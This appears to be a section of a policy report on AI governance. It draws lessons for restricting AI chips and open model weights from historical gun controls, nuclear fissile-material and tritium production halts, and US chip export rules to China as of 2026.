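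Delaying a release is still worthwhile when there is no good defence against the harm, because each month of delay is another month without the danger. If defenders need a year to prepare, however, delaying the release beyond that year adds little. Governments therefore have reason to hold back models with dangerous biological capabilities for longer than models that are only good at finding flaws that software makers can repair.

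## What gun controls show about closing supply to a durable stock

No government has cut off the supply of AI chips or open models for long enough to show how much the existing ones still matter. Guns also last for many years, and governments have tried to cut off their supply several times. Some governments banned new guns but exempted old ones, some bought old ones back, and some lost control of whole arsenals.

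### How many guns there are and how long they last

The world had just over a billion guns in 2017, according to Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings*. Civilians owned 857 million of them, armed forces 133 million and police 23 million. The 2006 estimate for civilians was 650 million, which implies growth of about 2.5% a year, although some of the increase probably reflects better counting.

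Nobody has good measurements of how fast guns disappear. Researchers often assume that about 1% are lost, scrapped or destroyed each year, which gives a half-life of 69 years. The best check on that assumption comes from the US federal register of machine guns, because the law has barred additions to its civilian part since 1986. Civilians could legally buy and sell 182,619 machine guns in the mid-2000s, according to Small Arms Review's *182,619*. The Truth About Guns, a website for gun owners, put the number at 175,977 in February 2016, which implies a loss of about 0.4% a year.

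The loss looks faster over a longer period. Small Arms Review estimates that civilians could buy about 250,000 machine guns in 1986. A fall to 175,977 over the next 30 years is a loss of 1.2% a year, though the starting figure is a rough estimate. People take good care of guns this valuable, so ordinary guns may well disappear faster, but probably still more slowly than the 2% to 4% a year that seems likely for well-cooled AI chips.

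### The 1994 US ban on assault weapons and large magazines

In September 1994, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and possession of what the law called assault weapons. These were semi-automatic guns, which fire one bullet for each pull of the trigger, with military features such as folding stocks. The law also banned most magazines (the containers that feed cartridges into a gun) that held more than ten cartridges. The ban was to last ten years and exempted guns and magazines made before it took effect.

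Americans at the time owned an exempted stock of about 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines, according to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department.

The stock also grew because of the ban. While Congress debated the law, the prices of some assault weapons rose by 50% or more as dealers and collectors bought them to resell later. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice as many in 1994 as in an average year from 1989 to 1993, which brought prices back to about their old level by 1996. Gun buying also rose in Virginia in 2026, before a state ban due to begin on July 1. Fox News (2026) reported 75,376 background checks on gun buyers in May, compared with 37,167 a year earlier. According to The Firearm Blog's *Gun Sales Are Booming In Virginia Ahead Of “Assault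 Firearm” Ban* (2026), checks do not correspond exactly to sales, and Virginia's law, like the federal one, exempts guns made before it starts.

The 1994 law also exempted magazines made before the ban, wherever in the world they were, so companies could keep importing old ones. Importers brought in 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000 and had government permission for 47 million. They had to certify that each magazine was made before the ban, but Koper and colleagues note that officials could hardly check. Gun industry sources estimated that 25 million large magazines were available in 1995. Imports added about 3% of that number a year, so the ban did not shrink the stock in its first six years unless magazines wore out faster than that.

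Prices did rise. A large magazine for a handgun cost nearly 80% more in 1998 than in 1993, after allowing for inflation, though magazines for rifles had returned to their old price by then. But criminals did not use large magazines less in the years after the ban:

| Place | Guns counted | Share with large magazines before the ban | Share after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | Guns from violent crimes | 14% (1993) | 14% (1995–2003) |
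| Milwaukee | Guns from murder investigations | 21% (1991–1993) | 32% (1995–1998) |
| Anchorage | Handguns sent for forensic tests | 26% (1992–1993) | 22% (1995–2002) |

The fall in Anchorage was small enough to be due to chance. Koper and colleagues blame the lack of a decline on the immense stock of exempted magazines and the imports.

Assault weapons became rarer in crime fairly quickly. Their share of the guns police recovered fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied. Nationally, it fell from 5.4% in 1992–1993 to 1.6% in 2001–2002, but the national figures are less reliable because police were at first more likely to report assault weapons than other guns and later began reporting nearly all the guns they recovered.

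Most of the decline was in assault pistols. Their makers' output fell by 80% within three years, and buyers showed little interest in the legal versions. Rifle buyers accepted legal versions more readily. Manufacturers removed a few features to make their rifles legal, and by 1999 they were producing more of the altered rifles than they had of the originals in 1994. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for gun control, estimated that companies made over a million slightly altered assault weapons during the ban.

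Neither change clearly reduced gun violence. Assault weapons had been used in only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and criminals who gave them up could still fit large magazines to other guns.

### What happened to large magazines after ten years

Evidence that the magazine ban had begun to work came only after it expired in September 2004. In Virginia, where police record the magazines of the guns they seize, the share with large magazines started to fall around 1998 (IRE, *During federal gun ban, data show drop in high-capacity magazines*). Police recovered 944 handguns with large magazines in 1997, 452 in 2004, and 986 in 2009, after sales had resumed (The Trace, 2019). Crime in general was falling during the ban, which could explain the lower count, but guns with large magazines also fell as a share of all recovered guns, to a low of 10% in 2004, before rising to 22% in 2010 (Fallis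 and Grimaldi, 2011, *Va. data show drop in criminal firepower during assault gun ban*).

The ban had a visible effect in Virginia after about four years, and the number of seized handguns with large magazines took ten years to halve. Koper told Fallis and Grimaldi that the ban was perhaps "finally starting to make a dent in the market" when it ended. These data cover only one state, and police may have changed which guns they seized, but the reversal after 2004 makes coincidence less likely.

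Old magazines remained easy to buy until the ban ended. In the summer of 2004, a 22-year-old in Roanoke bought a pistol and two extended magazines made before 1994. The magazines cost $135 and the sale was legal. Three nights later he fired 33 bullets into a crowd, killing one person and wounding two.

A ban that expires after ten years may therefore end just as it starts to work, and reinstating it later means starting again with a larger stock. Bradley Buckles, who ran the federal firearms agency ATF from 1999 to 2004, thought that so many large magazines were in circulation by 2011 that a new ban might make no difference for 20 years.

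Maryland banned the sale of large magazines in 2013 but let people keep the ones they had. Three years later, 22% of the guns Baltimore police recovered had large magazines, and The Trace (2017) counted more such guns that year than in any other since at least 2010. Three years would also have been too early to see an effect in Virginia.

### The closed register of machine guns

A 1934 US law required owners of machine guns, which keep firing as long as the trigger is held, to register them and pay a $200 tax, the equivalent of several thousand dollars today. A later law gave people who had not registered theirs 30 days to do so without punishment, ending on December 1, 1968. After that, nobody could register an existing gun, and any unregistered one was contraband, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's report *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National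 Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*. On May 19, 1986, Congress also closed the register to new civilian machine guns, but owners could keep and sell those already registered.

The price of an M16 rifle rose from about $1,200 in 1986 to between $25,000 and $40,000 in 2024, according to Boise Gun Club's *Legal Details*. That is roughly 7 to 12 times as much after inflation. A hobby club is not an ideal source, but AmmoLand (2026), a gun-rights outlet, also describes registered machine guns that cost more than a new luxury car.

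Registered machine guns hardly ever appear in crime, but they were rare in crime before the 1986 law too, so the law deserves little credit for that. The political scientist Robert Spitzer, who studies gun policy, called the freeze "a fairly small step" beyond the rules of 1934. It probably kept machine guns from becoming common later. At today's prices, a criminal who could afford one would usually buy something cheaper, and owners have a strong reason not to lose them.

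The register has not stopped people from making unregistered machine guns. A small device, which can be 3D-printed, makes an ordinary semi-automatic pistol fully automatic. US police recovered more than 5,000 of these devices between 2017 and 2021. People can convert pistols from the far larger legal stock, which the 1986 law did not restrict.

### Australia's buybacks

Australia went further and removed part of the stock. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, its governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and required owners to sell them to the state. Owners handed in about 650,000 guns. This is commonly estimated at a fifth of the stock, but estimates vary because nobody knew how many guns there were.

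Researchers still disagree about how many lives Australia's 1996 gun reforms saved. Gun deaths fell afterwards, but they had already been falling. Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found in 2010 that gun suicides fell most in the states that had bought back the most guns per person, but the effect on murders was less certain. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran had found in 2007 no clear change from the earlier trend in the murder rate. Australia has few gun murders to study, and the buyback's effect is hard to separate from that of the stricter licensing introduced with it.

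The number of guns in Australia rose again while the ban stayed in place, because people could still buy other types. The country had removed a fifth of its guns once, but imports continued every year. By 2025 Australians owned over four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, though the banned types remained much scarcer than before.

In December 2025, attackers killed people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach with legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. New South Wales, where the attack happened, then limited most owners to four guns and began buying back the surplus on November 2, 2026. The buyback was expected to affect hundreds of thousands of guns, according to i24NEWS's *New South Wales to launch Australia's largest gun buyback after three decades* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's NSW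 to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026) gives an estimate of up to 274,000 guns, belonging to about 50,000 licence holders.

Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reported that people surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in 8,946 more. Together that is about 4% of the guns affected. It is too soon to call the buyback a failure, because owners of valuable guns have good reason to wait. The state now pays up to A$1,000 for most guns but will pay up to A$10,000 for valuable ones from early 2027.

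The buyback's limited coverage is a bigger problem. Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, which has about 23,000 guns (CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026)), have joined the national scheme. Some other states run their own schemes, and some have ruled out a buyback.

### Why new guns matter more than their numbers suggest

Criminals tend to use newer guns, so a ban on new ones could affect them sooner than the decades it would take if they picked guns at random from the whole stock. In 1976 the legal scholar Franklin Zimring reported that new handguns made up a much larger share of the handguns police seized in US cities than of all the handguns people owned.

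Later figures also show that recently sold guns are overrepresented among those police seize. When police request a trace, ATF follows the gun from the factory to its first retail buyer, which shows how long ago it was first sold. In a 1997 ATF study of 17 cities, guns sold less than three years earlier made up between 22% and 54% of those seized, depending on the city and the age of the person who had them. Americans then owned around 200 million guns and bought about five million new ones a year, so guns that new were about 7% or 8% of the stock. They were therefore three to seven times as common among seized guns as among guns in general. In federal data for 2017 to 2021, close to half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer had first been sold no more than three years earlier.

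Tracing exaggerates this difference somewhat because old guns are harder to trace, especially those sold before 1968, when dealers did not have to keep records. For much of the 1990s, ATF usually did not trace guns more than five to ten years old. But this bias would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

The likely explanation is that most old guns are out of criminals' reach, in the homes of people who don't plan to sell them. Gangs and armed groups own only a small fraction of civilian guns, but these can account for a disproportionate amount of violence, as the Small Arms Survey observes. These groups also lose guns quickly, because police seize some and members throw away others that could connect them to a crime. The replacements are often guns that someone recently bought from a retailer and passed on. Guns in criminal use are thus a small part of the total stock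 that turns over much faster than the rest, so a control on new sales affects that part much sooner.

New pistols sold after 1994 came with ten-round magazines. As these pistols reached criminals, they replaced older guns that had larger magazines, which may also be why large magazines became rarer in Virginia's crime statistics although the national stock had barely shrunk.

But people who can't get a new gun may turn to an old one. *The only friend I had was my gun*, a 2025 study of US school shootings, found that before 1993 only one of 11 shooters had taken the gun from home. Between 1993 and 2005, only two of 24 had obtained a gun legally, and access shifted to guns already in the home. Legal purchases resumed after the assault weapons ban expired. The study concludes that the restrictions redirected access instead of preventing it. The numbers are small, and a ban on certain models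 can't explain why teenagers stopped buying guns of all kinds. Other laws of the time, such as the 1994 ban on handgun possession by minors, may have mattered more. Still, a household gun, often decades old, was an adequate substitute for most of these shooters.

### Looted arsenals and ammunition

A government can also lose control of a stock that is not growing. In March 1997, after pyramid schemes collapsed and many Albanians lost their savings, crowds broke into army depots across the country and took, by most estimates, more than half a million guns. Many of the guns ended up with fighters in neighbouring Kosovo, and collection programmes in the following years recovered well under half. In Libya in 2011, rebels and civilians emptied the Gaddafi government's depots. UN investigators later reported Libyan weapons in at least a dozen countries, including Mali, where a rebellion began in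 January 2012.

Officials reconstructed Albania's losses from incomplete army records, and nobody has a reliable count for Libya. It is also hard to tell how much the looted guns added to violence in places that had other sources of weapons. But both cases show that controls on new production can do little about the looting of existing stockpiles. Armies hold 133 million guns, which would take the world's factories many years to make.

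The closest parallel in AI is a leak of model weights, like that of Meta's LLaMA. An inventory can reveal that guns are missing from a depot, but it would not reveal that someone has copied weights, because the original stays in place.

Restricting ammunition is often suggested as a way to control guns that nobody can find. A gun is useless without ammunition, and each cartridge works only once, so an owner has to keep buying. Ammunition controls should therefore work much faster than gun controls. The evidence is weak here too, because few governments have restricted ammunition tightly while leaving guns alone. Such controls may also achieve less than this reasoning suggests, because cartridges stored in a dry place last for decades, hobbyists refill used ones, and the looters in Albania took hundreds of millions of rounds along with the guns.

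Price may not deter people much either. Koper and colleagues make this point about magazines, which also complement a gun but are not used up. In the early 1990s, a TEC-9 assault pistol cost about $260 and a large magazine for it about $16.50. Doubling the magazine's price would have raised the total by only 6%, and people who can pay for the gun can nearly always pay for the magazine.

### How far the comparison holds for chips and models

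Chips resemble guns in the ways that matter most for counting them. Nobody can copy a chip, an owner who sells one no longer has it, and each chip can do only so much work at a time. A government could therefore buy back chips, as Australia did with guns. Buying back model weights would be pointless, because the seller could keep a copy.

The world's AI computing capacity also grows much faster than its stock of guns. Civilian guns increased by about 2.5% a year, and computing capacity, at its recent pace, grows by that proportion in about ten days. A control on new chips would therefore cover most computing power within a year or two, whereas a control on new guns takes decades to cover most guns. But the same growth would make a rush before a ban a bigger problem. US gun makers added perhaps a few hundred thousand assault weapons before the September 1994 ban, a modest share of the total.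 If a ban on new chips were announced a year ahead, ordinary growth alone would more than double the exempted computing capacity before the ban took effect.

The wording of an exemption also affects how much supply a law cuts off. The 1994 law exempted magazines by their date of manufacture, which let old foreign ones in. A rule that exempted all chips made before 2027 would similarly let a country go on importing used ones. The machine-gun law exempted only items already on a register, so officials could check every later sale against it. That law worked as a limit because registration had begun half a century before Congress closed the register. AI chips will be easier to register now than after data centres have resold them.

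People who misuse AI also seem likely to prefer new supply, but for a different reason. A gun from 1990 kills as well as one from 2020, and criminals often have new guns because they are easier to get or have no link to earlier crimes. New AI models, however, are much more capable than old ones. Ending the release of new open models would deny attackers that improvement. Gun buyers in the 1990s could buy slightly altered versions of banned guns legally, but attackers would have no such substitute unless the rule was badly written. They would still have the old models, which are far easier to get than guns kept in strangers' homes.

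The comparison with ammunition is more encouraging for controls on chips. Weights are free to download, so computing power is nearly the whole cost of using a large model. If chip rents doubled, running a model on rented chips would cost nearly twice as much, whereas doubling the price of a magazine would barely have changed the cost of using a TEC-9. Unlike cartridges, rented computing time can't be stored. Customers who don't own chips therefore have to keep coming back, and each time the provider has another chance to ask who is using the chips and for what.

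## What fissile material controls show about stocks that barely decay

Guns wear out slowly, but the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons hardly decay at all. Governments have argued since the 1950s about whether to stop producing them for weapons, and several have stopped. Most modern warheads also need tritium, a gas that decays fairly quickly. Some physicists therefore hoped that withholding tritium would shrink arsenals, whereas a production ban could only cap them.

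### Uranium, plutonium and tritium

Fissile materials can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can do this (Frieß, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025*). Enrichment plants raise that share. At 20% or more, the uranium is classed as highly enriched (HEU), and weapons usually contain uranium enriched to over 90%. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors, and chemical plants separate it from the used fuel.

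Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that also comes from reactors. It can't make a bomb by itself, but a few grams make one much more powerful. When the chain reaction heats tritium and deuterium, another form of hydrogen, their nuclei fuse and release neutrons that speed up the chain reaction. Cochran, Paine and Norris estimate in *Awash in Tritium* (1991) that warheads contain about four grams of tritium on average.

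| | Half-life | Lost each year | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | One part in a billion | Practically all |
| Plutonium-239, the main kind in weapons | 24,100 years | 0.003% | 99.97% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 5.5% | 57% |
| Well-cooled AI chips, for comparison | 17 to 34 years | 2% to 4% | 66% to 82% |

At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and by that measure the 140 tonnes would be enough for more than 17,000 bombs.

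### What production halts achieved

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all appear to have stopped producing fissile material for weapons decades ago. The stocks in this table are the estimates of Frieß and colleagues for material in weapons or available for them:

| Country | HEU (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) | Production |
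|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | Ended 1988 (HEU for weapons) and 2010 (plutonium) |
| United States | 361 | 38 | Ended 1992 (HEU) and 1988 (plutonium) |
| France | 25 | 6 | Ended 1996 (HEU) and 1992 (plutonium) |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | Ended 1962 (HEU) and 1995 (plutonium) |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | Ended 1987 (HEU) and 1991 (plutonium) |
| Pakistan | 5.5 | 0.6 | Continues |
| India | None | 0.7 | Plutonium continues |
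| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | Plutonium probably continues |
| North Korea | Unknown | 0.04 | Plutonium continues |

These halts limit how many weapons each country can build. China's 2.9 tonnes of plutonium would supply roughly 700 warheads at the commonly estimated four kilograms each, and China already has at least 600. A much larger arsenal would probably require new production.

The ceiling holds only while production stays halted. China has finished building a plant that could process 200 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, and Frieß and colleagues list its purpose, civilian or military, as uncertain. Used fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so the plant could separate about two tonnes a year, equal to most of China's weapons stock. Weapon designers prefer purer plutonium, but this kind also works. The latest figures China has published for its civilian plutonium are for 2016, according to the International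 Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

Ending production did not reduce the stocks. Governments dismantled tens of thousands of warheads after the Cold War but kept much of the material. France has said it will make new warheads from the material in those it retired in the 1990s if necessary.

### The dispute over existing stocks

A production ban favours whoever already has the largest stock. Between 1957 and 1970 the United States pressed for an international shutdown of plants that made weapons material. The Soviet Union refused, pointing out that the American stock was much larger (Smith 1989, *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*).

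The idea returned after the Cold War. In March 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon worked out terms for negotiating a ban at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva. Under these terms, known as the Shannon mandate, the talks would cover the production of fissile material for weapons, and any country could also raise the issue of existing stocks. Countries that disagreed about whether the treaty should cover those stocks could therefore agree to negotiate without settling the matter first.

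States still haven't agreed on what a fissile material treaty should cover. The established nuclear powers and India want to ban only future production. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks too, and it alone can block negotiations because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024) reports that in October 2024 Pakistan's representative called a treaty limited to future production "a non-starter" that would "perpetuate asymmetries". *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva, describes such a treaty as "cost free" for its supporters.

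Pakistan has a point about the disadvantage a production ban would impose. The United States has about 60 times as much weapons plutonium as Pakistan, and under a ban that ratio would stay the same for centuries. But Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, reports that the balance in South Asia matters most to Pakistan. India has no more material officially available for weapons than Pakistan does. But it also has an estimated 11 tonnes of power-reactor plutonium outside international inspection, which it intends to use as reactor fuel. At eight kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for more than 1,300 bombs. Pakistan also gains from delaying a ban, because it can keep producing fissile material in the meantime.

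A worldwide freeze on new AI chips would probably meet the same objection from countries that have few chips. Governments would also have to agree on which chips count. Most AI chips are in commercial data centres, but their owners could switch them to military work far more easily than India could turn reactor fuel into bombs.

As of late 2026, there is still no treaty. At that year's Conference on Disarmament, the United States complained that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without an official moratorium on production, according to CISS's *STRAT VIEW 2026* (2026). A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement, as the previous two had (Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026)). France announced at that conference that it would urge the five powers to discuss a moratorium. Officials from the five met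 in New York in early October, but by November none of their governments had publicly described the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

### Attempts to reduce the stocks

Uranium and plutonium stocks shrink only if somebody uses up or destroys the material. The largest effort to reduce them began in 1993, when the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled Soviet warheads. Russian plants diluted it into ordinary reactor fuel, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. Officials equated the total with 20,000 warheads. Russia now has about 680 tonnes of HEU, roughly two-fifths less than the 1,180 tonnes it might have had without the purchase.

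The purchase worked largely because the uranium was valuable. It supplied up to a tenth of US electricity, and Russia badly needed the money. According to a 2020 essay published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the value of the fuel hugely offset the cost of dismantling the weapons.

Plutonium had no such market, because turning it into reactor fuel costs more than making fuel from fresh uranium. Governments had to pay for the conversion. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mainly by this method. The American fuel factory ran far over budget, and the United States proposed diluting its plutonium and burying it instead. Russia objected that someone could recover it later, and suspended the agreement in 2016 as relations worsened over Ukraine.

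The United States cancelled its factory in 2018. It ended the dilution programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry. Russia formally left the agreement that October, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Frieß and colleagues say the future of another 25 tonnes is uncertain, because the Russian law that ended the agreement may also have cancelled a promise not to use them for military purposes.

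AI chips are more like the uranium than the plutonium, since they earn money in peaceful use. But dilution made the uranium unusable in bombs while leaving it useful for power stations. Nothing comparable can be done to an installed chip, so one that can run a hospital's model can still run a hacker's.

### The proposal to let tritium decay

In September 1988 J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, proposed in *Science* with several colleagues that the United States and the Soviet Union stop producing tritium. With no new supply, the tritium remaining after *t* years would be

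tritium left = original stock × (1/2)^(*t* / 12.3)

That is a loss of 5.5% a year, which leaves about 57% after ten years. If each warhead still needed the same amount, the number of working warheads would fall at that rate.

Owners could not avoid this by putting less tritium in every warhead, because a warhead's explosive power falls steeply when it contains less than a certain amount. According to the SIPRI essay, Britain's Trident warhead has a yield equivalent to 100,000 tonnes of TNT, but only about 300 tonnes without tritium. A government would therefore concentrate its remaining tritium in fewer and fewer weapons. Mark described the decay as a "built-in deadline" for negotiating arms reductions.

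Alfred Peaslee, a Los Alamos official, had described the same effect in 1981, but as a danger to the arsenal. He warned that halting production would disable half of the weapons that used tritium within about a decade (Loy 2024, *Tritium Matters*).

Mark's proposal had many critics, including supporters of arms control. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists endorsed a ban on producing plutonium but opposed one on tritium because it might affect the two sides unequally. Reserves could easily have that effect, since a country with a third more tritium than it needed could go five years before losing any warheads.

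Scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, argued that a government could design weapons that needed little or no tritium, or secretly make it in civilian reactors. Replacing what decays in a thousand warheads with four grams each would take only about 220 grams a year. When the United States later began making tritium at Watts Bar, a power station in Tennessee, the first harvest was 223 grams, according to *Quenching the Nuclear Stockpile’s Thirst for Tritium* (Beldio, 2026). Because such small amounts matter, Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, designed controls to cover every route by which someone could divert more than one gram a year.

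An internal Energy Department memo called the proposal "dangerously simplistic". Linton Brooks of the National Security Council dismissed it as "a technical solution to a political problem" because it would force cuts whether or not they made the country safer.

The two governments never signed such an agreement, but the United States stopped making tritium anyway. Its last production reactor shut down in 1988 because of safety problems, and about 15 years passed before the country began making tritium again. The next table compares the decay of the 1988 tritium stock with the size of the arsenal, using warhead numbers that the US government later declassified:

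| | Tritium left from 1988 | US warheads | Warheads as a share of 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100% | 23,200 | 100% |
| 1992 | 80% | 13,700 | 59% |
| 2003 | 43% | 10,000 | 43% |

Over the whole period, the arsenal shrank by as much as Mark's proposal would have required, but the timing shows that a lack of tritium was not the cause. By 1992 the United States had retired twice as many warheads as tritium decay would have required, because the Cold War was ending. The retired weapons then supplied tritium for the rest. Halving an arsenal frees enough tritium to maintain the other half for another 12.3 years.

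These cuts also kept postponing the date when the country would need new tritium. In 1991 Cochran and colleagues calculated that existing tritium could maintain about 12,000 warheads until 2000, or last until 2014 if the arsenal fell to 4,000 by 2010. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, estimated that the supply would last until 2012, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Tritium Deficit*.

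The government built up a new supply of tritium before it ran short. Watts Bar was expected to produce about 3,400 grams in the 18-month cycle that ended in 2025, or almost 2,300 grams a year. At four grams per warhead, a year's output would offset a year's decay in about 10,000 warheads, ignoring losses in processing and storage. Beldio, an official at the agency that maintains US warheads, writes that a decision to expand the arsenal should not depend on whether a material is available.

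Withholding a decaying material can therefore shrink a durable stock only if its owners can't replace what decays. The United States could replace its tritium, and no agreement stopped it from doing so. A country that can't make its own AI chips is in a weaker position, but its chips fail more slowly than tritium decays.

### How much was there to begin with

A limit on total stocks also requires knowing how much existed before it began. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they can measure:

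unexplained difference = opening stock + production − recorded removals − measured stock

The result is rarely zero. In 2012 the US government published an account of all the plutonium it had made or acquired since 1944. It could not account for 2.4 of about 112 tonnes, or 2%. That would be enough for 300 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

The government found no sign of theft. Early operators had only estimated how much plutonium their reactors produced, and some of it had stuck in pipes or gone out with the waste. Old records don't always help. At Hanford, the Washington state site that made most of America's early plutonium, investigators studying a burial ground concluded that even the accounting records for weapons material had been destroyed, according to a document that Loy quotes.

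Outsiders know far less. The estimate for Russia's weapons HEU is 672 tonnes, give or take 120. That margin is larger than the combined HEU stocks of all countries except Russia and the United States. The usual estimate for France is 25 tonnes, but a 2014 analysis suggests the true figure could be 6 to 10 tonnes, because the enrichment plant may have been smaller and run for less time than researchers had assumed.

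South Africa shows how much work it takes to gain confidence in a declared stock. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA had to check whether it had kept any back. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235. Small measurement errors can produce such a discrepancy. If an enrichment plant has left 1,000 tonnes of waste uranium, misjudging its uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points changes the balance by 100 kilograms, enough for four bombs.

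South Africa gave inspectors the plant's old operating records and let them visit former weapons sites and interview staff. The IAEA concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. But this was one small programme, and the government had strong reasons to cooperate. The much larger Russian or American stock would be considerably harder to check, even with the same openness.

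The effect of an unexplained difference depends on the purpose of the agreement. When two countries have thousands of warheads each, material for another 300 hardly changes the balance. If both agreed to give up nuclear weapons, the same amount could make one of them the only nuclear power. For the same reason, a ban on dangerous training runs needs a more complete count of existing chips than an agreement that lets rivals keep many of their chips.

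### Where the comparison breaks down

A ceiling on fissile material is a firmer limit than a ceiling on chips would be. A tonne of plutonium makes about as many bombs today as it did in 1990, while better training methods let even a slowly shrinking stock of chips do more each year.

Model weights need chips to run, much as warheads need tritium. But a warhead barely works without its few grams of tritium, while someone with fewer chips can still run the same model more slowly. Losing a few per cent of the world's chips each year would therefore not disable the same percentage of a model's copies.

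Nuclear accounting doesn't work for the model weights themselves. If a tonne of uranium leaves a plant, the plant has a tonne less, and inspectors can weigh what remains. Copying weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect a copy by checking what remains. Even a perfect record of every training run would show which models exist but not how many people have them.

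## What controls on new chips still achieve

A government can make chips harder to get, even though it can't take back a published model. A chip shortage can reduce risk by limiting how many copies of existing models an actor can run and by slowing the training of the next open models.

### How many copies a supply of chips can run

The weights of Kimi K3 require at least 18 H100s, so 100,000 H100s can hold about 5,500 copies. Using 24 chips per copy is more practical because it leaves 520 gigabytes free for users' text, and at that rate they can hold about 4,200.

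One copy of a model can serve many requests at once. To produce a token, the chips have to read weights from their memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, a chip can apply the weights it has fetched to hundreds of requests before it fetches the next ones. At best, 24 H100s can read all of Kimi K3's weights about 55 times a second, and each pass produces one token for every request in the batch. A batch of 200 requests would get up to 11,000 tokens a second in total, with 2.6 gigabytes of free memory for each request. Real services are slower, but they still benefit from batching.

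| H100s available | Copies, at 24 chips each | Simultaneous requests, at 200 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,200 | 830,000 |
| 10,000 | 420 | 83,000 |
| 24 | 1 | 200 |

Losing 90% of the chips would end mass use. A company with 500,000 people using the model at once would have to turn most of them away. But a hacker trying to break into one network needs only a single copy, or a small share of one.

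Harmful use would probably fall by less than 90%, because scarcity raises the price of renting chips and the users who gain least from the model give it up first. Fraud that earns more than the chips cost will continue. Export controls also apply to particular countries, so criminals can often rent chips elsewhere. Chip shortages therefore most constrain governments and large companies that want to run AI on a huge scale, for surveillance or large teams of agents.

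Smaller models weaken even this effect. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At four bits per parameter, its weights would fit on five H100s. If Z.ai is right, one server can now run a model as capable as those that needed three.

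### US controls at the end of 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20, but the government required licences for those too in April 2025.

The policy then loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Under the January 2026 rule, officials decide on each application separately. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of a product to China to half of what US customers receive, and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with computing power equal to about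 half of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025.

Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

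By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. This figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation. The figures are hard to reconcile because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted undelivered chips as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller. Either way, for much of 2026 China's own government did more than Washington to keep H200s out.

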